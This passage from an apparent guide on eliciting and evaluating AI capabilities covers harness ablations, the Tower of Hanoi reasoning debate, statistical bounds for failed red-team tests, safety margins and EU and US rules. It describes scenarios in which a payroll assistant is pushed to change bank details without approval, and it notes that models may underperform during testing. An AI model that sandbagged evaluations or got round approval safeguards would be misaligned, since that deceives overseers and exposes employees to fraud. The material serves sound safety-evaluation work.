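| A much weaker model in the same harness | 12 | Near 80: the harness does most of the work |
| Harness without the calculator | 34 | Near 80: the calculator adds little |
| Harness without the rule sheet | 77 | Near 20: the model needs the sheet to know the rules |
| Harness without the checking step | 79 | Near 20: the model rarely gets the answer right first time |
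| Model alone, asked only to write down the calculation | 78 | Near 20: the model doesn't know what to calculate |

These results suggest that the model already had a correct method for working out holiday pay but made arithmetic mistakes. The last test is the most direct evidence because it measures the model's part of the job without the harness.

Testing with a weaker model is a milder version of running the harness with the model's replies blanked out. A low score is hard to interpret because the weaker model may be unable to use the calculator, so the technician should choose a model that can at least use the tools.

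Removing one part at a time can also mislead her if two parts do the same job. For example, the rule sheet and the checking step might prevent the same mistakes, so that removing either barely lowers the score but removing both lowers it by 30 points. With three parts, she can test all eight combinations, but ten parts would have 1,024, so she would have to choose which to test. She should also ignore the one- and three-point differences in the table, which could easily be chance.

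Testers can't separate fine-tuning into parts this way, but they can give the same training to a model known to lack the skill, as in the relearning test on the pay agreement. If this control improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill to both models. For a commercial model, testers may have to use an older or smaller control, which might improve less only because it learns more slowly.

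The technician should also try the fine-tuned model on questions unlike the examples, such as sick pay under another country's rules. If it improves only on holiday pay, it may have learned little more than the pattern of those questions. If it improves on sick pay too, the training either brought out a broad skill the model already had or taught it a general method, and she needs the control model to tell which.

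### Apple's puzzles

A dispute that began with a study from Apple shows how much these controls matter. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum.

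The models had to list every move without tools. They did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell sharply at seven or eight and was close to zero beyond that. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason collapses once a problem is complex enough.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, the list would take roughly 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most about 64,000, so even a model that could solve the puzzle would have failed.

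This objection is sound for 13 disks or more, but it doesn't explain the failures with eight, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short, citing one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". But a list that stops early should still contain only legal moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

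Later experiments also suggest that output length was not the main problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks, and no model reached that limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without finishing.

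Two other experiments help separate knowing the method from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same point, so they probably weren't failing because they lacked a method. Lawsen instead asked models to write a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and left a computer to run it. He reports very high accuracy, but he ran too few trials to give a precise figure.

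Lawsen's result shows that the models could supply a working method, but not that they could carry out 32,767 moves. It also doesn't show that they could have devised the method themselves, because the program is a textbook exercise they had probably seen in training. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out writing code because it changes the task. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Their rule makes sense for a claim about a model without tools, but most people who need a long calculation will use a system that can run code.

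Lawsen was clearly right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The original tests included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with boats for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, and reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

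### Why models fail at a method they know

More recent models also fail suddenly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. Stronger models have come out since, so the size at which accuracy drops has probably changed.

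On the Tower of Hanoi, a sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence of pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues argue that it points to pattern matching because a model that truly followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But suppose a model follows the right method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting every move right is 0.999^255, or 77%, with eight disks, but only 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve, so its accuracy drops sharply even though its method stays the same.

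But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, then at the same error rate per move it would solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, yet it solved almost none.

Raju and Netrapalli have a possible explanation. When a model processes many similar tokens, such as digits or disk numbers, it gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant ones. They suggest that these small errors build up over a long text until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is:

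a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) ÷ Γ(q/2)

Here *r* measures the rate of small errors, *q* is roughly the number of ways an answer can go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Under this formula, accuracy is near 100% for short tasks and falls steeply as they get longer.

The formula fitted the results well for most combinations of eight tasks and three models, over about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified one method, the formula worked again. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove the explanation is right. But on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a simple rule for each move and relabeled the disks to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy still fell as the formula predicts, so the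 errors more likely came from carrying out the steps than from finding them.

A harness can make up for much of this weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a harness that splits a long task into small pieces. It completed a puzzle of more than a million moves, about what 20 disks require, without a mistake. Splitting up the task had not been enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so other parts of MAKER's design probably matter too. *LEAD* (2026) isolates one such factor by giving a model the best strategy and comparing how it does when it keeps its whole history in view with how it does when it sees only the current position and produces a single move.

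The Apple study therefore showed that certain models could not reliably write out long solutions, even when they had the method. It did not show that they lacked the method or that a system built around them would fail. The replies to the study also did not show that the models could have listed the moves unaided given more space.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning skill?

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new skills or makes it use its existing skills more reliably. A common test is to give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after the training, and compare the results. If the original model eventually solves every problem the trained one does, the training seems only to have made success more frequent.

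According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts but worse when given many. Suppose, for example, that the original model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 5%, and that training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 50%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

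There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that this training adds much. Like the locked math models, a model trained this way learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

But allowing many attempts can make the original model look better than it is. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. The choice of test matters as well. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts the same number of tokens. Both did about equally well on an older set of math problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on a 2024 competition and further ahead on the 2025 one. The newer questions may have required more reasoning, or the models may have been less likely to see them in training. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which favors the second explanation.

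Other researchers, including Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2025), argue that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills in new ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* supports them with an experiment on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The models trained on 12,800 single-step calculations in four artificial systems, one of them based on the Rubik's Cube, and were tested on 800 problems of two to five steps, which they had not practiced. Before training, they had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those previously failed problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged 60%.

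The paper's explanation is that small gains on each step multiply. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in about 0.24% of attempts (0.3^5). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem in about 17% of attempts (0.7^5). In the experiment, success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

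The paper counts this as a new capability because it defines capability as solving a problem within a practical number of attempts. But the same numbers could also support the view that the original model already had the capability. At 0.24% per attempt, it has a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts but a 91% chance in 1,000, so a problem that looked impossible may just have needed more attempts. The training seems to have made long solutions reliable for the first time, using steps the models could already sometimes do. It also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had mastered, which is consistent with the loss that Yue and colleagues found.

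Some of the strongest evidence that a model already had a skill comes from an experiment that involved no new training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training, the training that follows the initial training on text, changed the internal signals of a small Qwen model. They then added a converted version of this change to the signals of a larger model that had not been post-trained. The larger model's score on a math test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its own post-trained version.

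The adjustment came from a trained model, so the larger model had some outside help. But the adjustment only pushed the larger model's signals in a fixed direction at each layer, and that can hold very little mathematical knowledge. Most of the skill must already have been in the larger model's weights. A failure would have been less informative, because a similar technique in *The Elicitation Game* did not recover hidden skills that were known to exist.

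### When the distinction matters

A researcher who wants to explain how a model multiplies has to know whether the model does the multiplication itself or uses a calculator. If it uses a calculator, she won't find the mechanism by studying the model's weights.

The distinction also helps predict how a model will perform in other products. A model that depends on a calculator will multiply badly in any product without one. If the model can do the arithmetic itself and only needed a better prompt, it can probably do it in other products too.

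This distinction also matters for responsibility. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model on 50 harmless programming examples and it starts writing effective malware. If a control model trained on the same examples doesn't, most of the capability came from the developer. If the customer had used 50,000 samples of malware, much more of it would have come from the customer. The source of the capability doesn't settle who is to blame, because a developer may also be at fault for selling fine-tuning without checking what customers do with it.

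The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether a combined system can cause harm. If an attacker uses a model and a hacking program to break into a payroll database, the employees' records are equally exposed whichever of the two found the weakness, so the test should measure what the two can do together.

The source of the capability also matters when people choose a safeguard. Blocking access to the hacking program helps only if the model cannot carry out the attack without it. If a much weaker, freely available model does just as well with the same program, keeping the stronger model's weights secret will do little to prevent this kind of attack.

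### A matter of degree

Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. But a model can also learn something new from a prompt, and fine-tuning sometimes only brings out a capability the model already had, so the method alone doesn't show whether the capability is new.

It may be more useful to compare how much data and computation the model and a control model need to reach a certain level. Suppose the office's model reaches 70% on holiday pay after 50 examples, while the control needs 5,000. The office's model evidently already had most of what the task requires. If the control needs only 60, the examples probably taught both models most of the skill. Both figures depend on the quality of the examples and the training method, so these must be the same for both models.

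The number of examples means little without a control, because a capable model can learn something new quickly. Suppose the office invents a rule that everyone gets half a day off in the month of their birthday. A model might apply it correctly after one example, even though the rule couldn't have been in its weights. A control model equally good at following rules would learn it just as fast, which would show that the example had supplied the rule.

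This measure works for prompts and training but not for tools, because no number of examples describes what a calculator contributes.

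## What a failed test supports, how to report it and when to repeat it

Suppose the payroll office's administrator worries that a dishonest clerk could use the assistant to redirect a colleague's wages. The technician copies the payroll database and writes 60 scenarios in which someone asks the assistant to change an employee's bank account number without the approval the office requires. She runs each scenario once, and the assistant fails every time.

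Sixty failures don't show that the chance of success is zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the true success rate were higher than 4.9%, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, 5%, and works well for any test with no successes and at least 30 attempts.

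If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a clerk who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. The technician's result is therefore compatible with a system that a persistent thief could probably exploit. To be 95% confident that a clerk with 20 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the technician would need about 1,170 attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose she had written only six scenarios and run each ten times. If the assistant either always or never succeeds in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, so she has seen only six independent failures, and the upper bound on the share of scenarios it can do is 39%. If success varies by chance from run to run, ten failures still leave an upper bound of 26% for any one scenario. METR reports that results can vary a lot between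 runs of the same task, even when the software is set to pick the most likely token every time.

When a tester has to show that a model is below a threshold, her confidence interval may still include the threshold. METR advises rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it. Checking the results after each run gives her more chances to stop on a lucky result, so she has to widen the interval to allow for this.

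### Why more attempts don't close the elicitation gap

The 4.9% bound accounts only for chance variation between runs of the same configuration, since all 60 attempts used the same weights, harness, tools and prompt. If a different prompt would succeed half the time, the technician could record 60,000 failures with the old prompt without learning this. Similarly, OpenAI could have run GPT-5.6 Sol in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness a thousand times without discovering how two memory settings would affect its score.

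The bound also applies only to scenarios the assistant actually attempted. If the assistant had refused in 20 of the 60 scenarios, she would have 40 failures to count, and the upper bound would rise to 7.2%. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a model may also underperform during testing.

Evaluators allow for the elicitation gap by adding a safety margin to the measured score, forecasting how far the score could rise later, or comparing the model with a stronger one.

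### Safety margins and forecasts

A margin needs a scale on which to measure it. METR's 2024 protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and tasks at each later level take four times as long. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total, L. The score in hours is then:

H = 4^L ÷ 60

For example, a model might solve all the tasks at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and none of the longer ones. These fractions add up to 3.34, which gives a score of 1.7 hours. METR recommends raising this score to allow for later elicitation or further training before comparing it with the threshold for safeguards.

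Suppose the threshold is 8 hours. If better elicitation could add one full level, the score would quadruple to 6.8 hours, and the model would still be below the threshold. But when UK AISI gave models 20 times as many tokens on its hacking challenges, the best models' estimated horizon rose about sevenfold. A sevenfold rise would take this model to 12 hours, above the threshold, though the comparison is rough because UK AISI's measure differs from METR's.

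METR ran its GPT-4 experiment to help set such margins, but the figures are hard to apply elsewhere. METR chose moderately easy tasks, in some cases after checking that an agent could do a few of them, and this tends to exaggerate differences between agents. The 8-point gain from METR's own improvements is also weak evidence about a dangerous task on which a model scores zero.

The figures are also out of date. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found newer models still improving on hacking challenges at 100 times that budget. A margin based on the older models would probably be too small for the newer ones.

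The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, published in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the chance that safeguards will fail. It also suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been, which seems the most practical way to choose the size of the margin. If users raised the scores of a developer's last three models by 10, 15 and 25 points within six months of testing, a margin of 5 points would be hard to defend.

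The Code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have now. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each date. A tester can use a similar forecast for a model that is already in use. In the example above, the score would have to double a little more than twice to rise from 1.7 to 8 hours. If better tools and prompts double it every six months, that takes about 13 months. If they double it every three months, it takes less than seven. The tester can't know in advance which rate is right, so she should plan to test again before the earlier date.

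### Comparing a model with a stronger one

If people have used a stronger model for a year without serious harm, a weaker one is probably no more dangerous. To compare the two, a tester does not need to find either model's best performance, as long as the measured results fall short of it by a similar amount for both.

Under the Code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on tests of general ability and of the dangerous capability in question. This applies only if the developer also foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm and knows enough about the reference model to make the comparison. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment.

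Under the Code, a reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, but a developer can also use a model that was on the market before the Code was published. The developer then needs only to know that model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, so the comparison may be based on an absence of reported harm rather than a thorough test.

The comparison can also fail if developers have put more work into one model than the other. A new model in a plain harness may score below an older one in a harness that engineers spent a year improving, then overtake it once its own harness is improved as much. Differences in how the models are released matter too. A model behind an API may have caused no harm partly because the developer filters its output and closes suspicious accounts. Those protections are missing if another developer publishes the weights of a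 model with the same scores. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were stronger in this respect because they included models whose weights were already public.

### When failure by testers is evidence about attackers

Elicitation can do more than find capabilities. If a skilled team tries hard to get a model to do something and fails, a less skilled attacker will probably fail as well. The testers' best result then serves as an approximate upper limit on what the attacker could achieve. This argument depends on four conditions:

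- The testers can change everything the attacker can change.
- They have at least as much skill, time and money.
- The test tasks are no harder for the model than the real ones.
- The model, the attacker's access and the available methods stay much the same until the next test.

The payroll office can meet these conditions for a dishonest clerk. The technician knows more about the assistant than the clerk does, and she can try every kind of change he could make. Three weeks of her time is probably more than he would spend.

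Professional attackers are much harder to match. The Code calls for developers to protect their weights against groups comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Under the Code, 20 business days is also enough for most evaluations. In that time, five testers would put in 100 days of work, while ten attackers would put in about 600 over three months. The attackers would spend some of their time stealing the weights, and testers with better tools and knowledge of the model may get more done per day. Even so, a developer that relies on this argument for a theft scenario has to explain why its testers' effort was enough.

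The last condition is easier to meet when the developer keeps the weights private. New methods will still appear, but testers can read about them and repeat the test with each one. If the result gets worse, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights weakens the argument because anyone who downloads them can try to restore a dangerous skill, and all those people together have more time and ideas than any team of testers. If 500 groups try independently and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that group may publish its method. Recipients can also use techniques that didn't exist when the developer tested the model, and repeating the test would then be too late because the weights are already public.

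A failed test before an open release shows that the capability was hard to reach with the methods of the time, and a comparison with other open models can show how much the release adds. But the developer needs a larger safety margin than it would for a model it could withdraw.

### What to write down

A reader can't judge a failed test without knowing what the tester tried. The record below covers the payroll test and builds on the form for stating a capability claim. All the details are invented.

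| Entry | Payroll assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether clerks may use the assistant without supervision |
| Task | Change the bank account number in a test record without approval; an attempt succeeds if the number changes |
| Weights | Version 3.2, rounded to 8 bits, on the office's own server; checksum saved |
| Harness | The vendor's version 5.1, with its standard instructions; copy saved |
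| Tools and permissions | Database search and spreadsheet; may read pay records, needs approval to alter them |
| Settings | Maximum reasoning effort, default temperature |
| Budget | 20 minutes, or about 50,000 tokens, per attempt; three weeks of the technician's time beforehand |
| Attempts | 60 held-out scenarios, one attempt each; no successes and no refusals; 95% upper bound of 4.9% |
| Changes tried | 14 prompts and a longer time limit, on 40 development scenarios; no successes |
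| Changes not tried | A tool that runs code; fine-tuning |
| Who could make them | Clerks: prompts only. Administrator and vendor: all of these changes |
| Date | October 2, 2026; next test due by April 2, 2027 |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The technician can use it to confirm later that the server still holds the weights she tested, which she could not do with a version number alone.

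Every test leaves some changes untried, but the entry listing them is easy to leave out because it makes the test look incomplete. The administrator can use this entry to see which result to ask for before he connects a tool that runs code. If the report names who could make each change, readers can see whose behavior the test covers. Here it covers the clerks but not the administrator, who could fine-tune the model himself.

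If the technician had tested two configurations, she would need a record for each, much as ARC Prize labels its two scores for Astra.

The wording of the conclusion should match the record.

| The result supports | The result does not support |
|---|---|
| The assistant failed in all 60 attempts, so the 95% upper bound is 4.9% per attempt in this configuration | The assistant cannot change bank details without approval |
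| One technician spent three weeks and found no prompt that worked | No prompt works |
| Nobody has tested the assistant with a tool that runs code | A tool that runs code would make no difference |
| The test covered the kind of change that clerks can make | Nobody in the office could get the assistant to do this |

The statements in the right-hand column may all be true, but 60 failures are not enough to establish them. The report should also give the risk over a realistic number of tries. The administrator may be comfortable with a 4.9% risk per try, but the risk over 20 tries could still be above 60%.

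Clear wording matters more when the readers are not engineers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that test results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who reads "cannot" may price a policy as if the event were impossible.

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is legally presumed to be in this category. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

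The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", which is close to what this reference calls reachable capability. Developers who sign it commit, at a minimum, to matching the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and to testing it under conditions that match its expected use, for instance with an equivalent harness and tools. The Code's duties fall on providers of models, not providers of complete AI systems, but the assessment must still consider the software and computing power that people could foreseeably combine with the model.

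Testers should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would lower its scores. These measures address several causes of spurious failure that METR identified.

Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes how it elicited the model's capabilities and gives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, and list foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is particularly useful because the developer has to decide in advance what would change its mind. The public gets at most a summary, so outsiders may be unable to check how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

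Published accounts of elicitation vary in form. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code's standard. It notes that cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible token limits, and that some results from tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were for five attempts.

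The Code requires a new report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more computation per answer. It also requires one after serious incidents, changes in how people use the model, or major improvements in testing methods. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. For other events, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time".

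Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities and the ways it can act have not changed. A developer might read that exception as covering a model whose weights are unchanged, even if its customers' harnesses have improved a great deal. The separate rule about changes in use should prevent this, but only if the developer notices those changes.

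Between full assessments, the Code calls for lighter tests at points the developer chooses, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that sets such points for both light and full tests throughout development and deployment.

### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model it did not develop, for example by fine-tuning it, takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission uses computation as a sign of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which is the underlying question. If the company can't estimate how much computation went into training the original, the threshold for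 a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

A company that crosses the threshold normally only has to document its own changes. But if the model has systemic risk, the company must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat the developer's later fine-tuning as part of the same model's life, so its existing duties continue.

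The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission expects modifiers to cross the threshold only in exceptional cases. The threshold spares small companies a great deal of paperwork, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its capabilities change. A company could improve a model as much as the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, or undo unlearning as Che and colleagues did, with far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

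The original developer may therefore be the only party with a duty to consider what others' fine-tuning could do. The Code partly covers this, because it requires the developer to match the abilities of likely misusers before release.

### US guidance and company policies

The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and divides them into setting objectives, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. It came from CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

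DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the draft stresses recording settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. It also describes fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens, so that no system wins just by using more computation. A fixed budget is sensible for comparing models, but 500,000 weighted tokens would be too few to rule out a dangerous capability.

NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's guidance for outside testers, refers readers to the NIST draft for more on harness design and agent reliability. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so a tester who follows it still has to decide what a failed test means.

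The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate what the expected attacker could get from a model, using the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The framework can also require a new assessment when OpenAI enables fine-tuning, releases weights or adds significant features, if the old assessment no longer reasonably applies.

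Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy formerly called for reassessing a model once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The version in force since February 2026 centers on regular Risk Reports. Both companies wrote their own policies and can revise them, so anyone relying on a test result should check which version applied at the time.

### How the FCC approves software-defined radios

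Regulators have already dealt with machines that change through software. In a software-defined radio, software can alter the frequency range, signal type or maximum power without changing the hardware. If the FCC approved only the hardware, it would not know what the radio would transmit.

In 2001, the FCC introduced a procedure for these changes. If new software takes a radio outside its approved frequencies, signal types or power, the company that holds the approval must describe the change and submit test results for the radio with that software loaded. The company needs permission before it loads the software into the radios. Changes that don't worsen the radio's reported characteristics generally need no filing. Manufacturers must also take steps to stop users from loading unapproved software.

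The radio rule depends on how a change affects the signal, whereas the EU's one-third threshold depends on how much computation the change took. A one-line edit that doubles a radio's power needs approval, but a complete rewrite of the code may not if the signal stays the same. The duty to retest AI models would also make more sense if it depended on a change's effect rather than its size.

Radios are much easier to check because an engineer can measure frequency and power with an instrument and compare them with a short list of approved values. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a new memory setting may affect thousands of tasks that nobody thought to test. The FCC's approach also requires a manufacturer who can control what software the radio accepts. A developer can similarly control a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

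### When to test again

Repeating the full test after every small update would take a lot of work. The technician can start by rerunning the frozen setup on a few dozen scenarios and test further if the results change. This quick check is not enough after a change that could make new methods possible, such as adding a tool, because the system may never use the tool under the old prompt.

| Event | Example in the payroll office | What to repeat |
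|---|---|---|
| New weights | The vendor releases version 3.3, or the office switches from 8 to 4 bits | The full test, including the search for better prompts |
| New tool or permission | The administrator connects a tool that runs code | The search and the final test, with the tool |
| New harness or default setting | An update changes how the assistant handles memory | The quick check, then the full test if results differ |
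| Larger budget | A faster server allows ten times as many tokens per attempt | The final test at the new limit |
| Wider access | Someone copies the model file from the server | The full test, with fine-tuning |
| New method | Someone posts a prompt that defeats approval rules in a similar product | The final test, using that method |
| Success by a similar model | A weaker model completes the same task elsewhere | The search, starting from the setup that worked |
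| Incident or near miss | The log shows a change that nobody approved | The steps that led to it, then the full test |
| Flaw in the test | The scorer missed changes made through the spreadsheet | Every affected attempt |
| Passage of time | Six months go by with none of these events | A short search with current methods |

The technician also needs a fixed date for repeating the test, because the office will notice a new server but may never hear about a prompt that someone has posted online.
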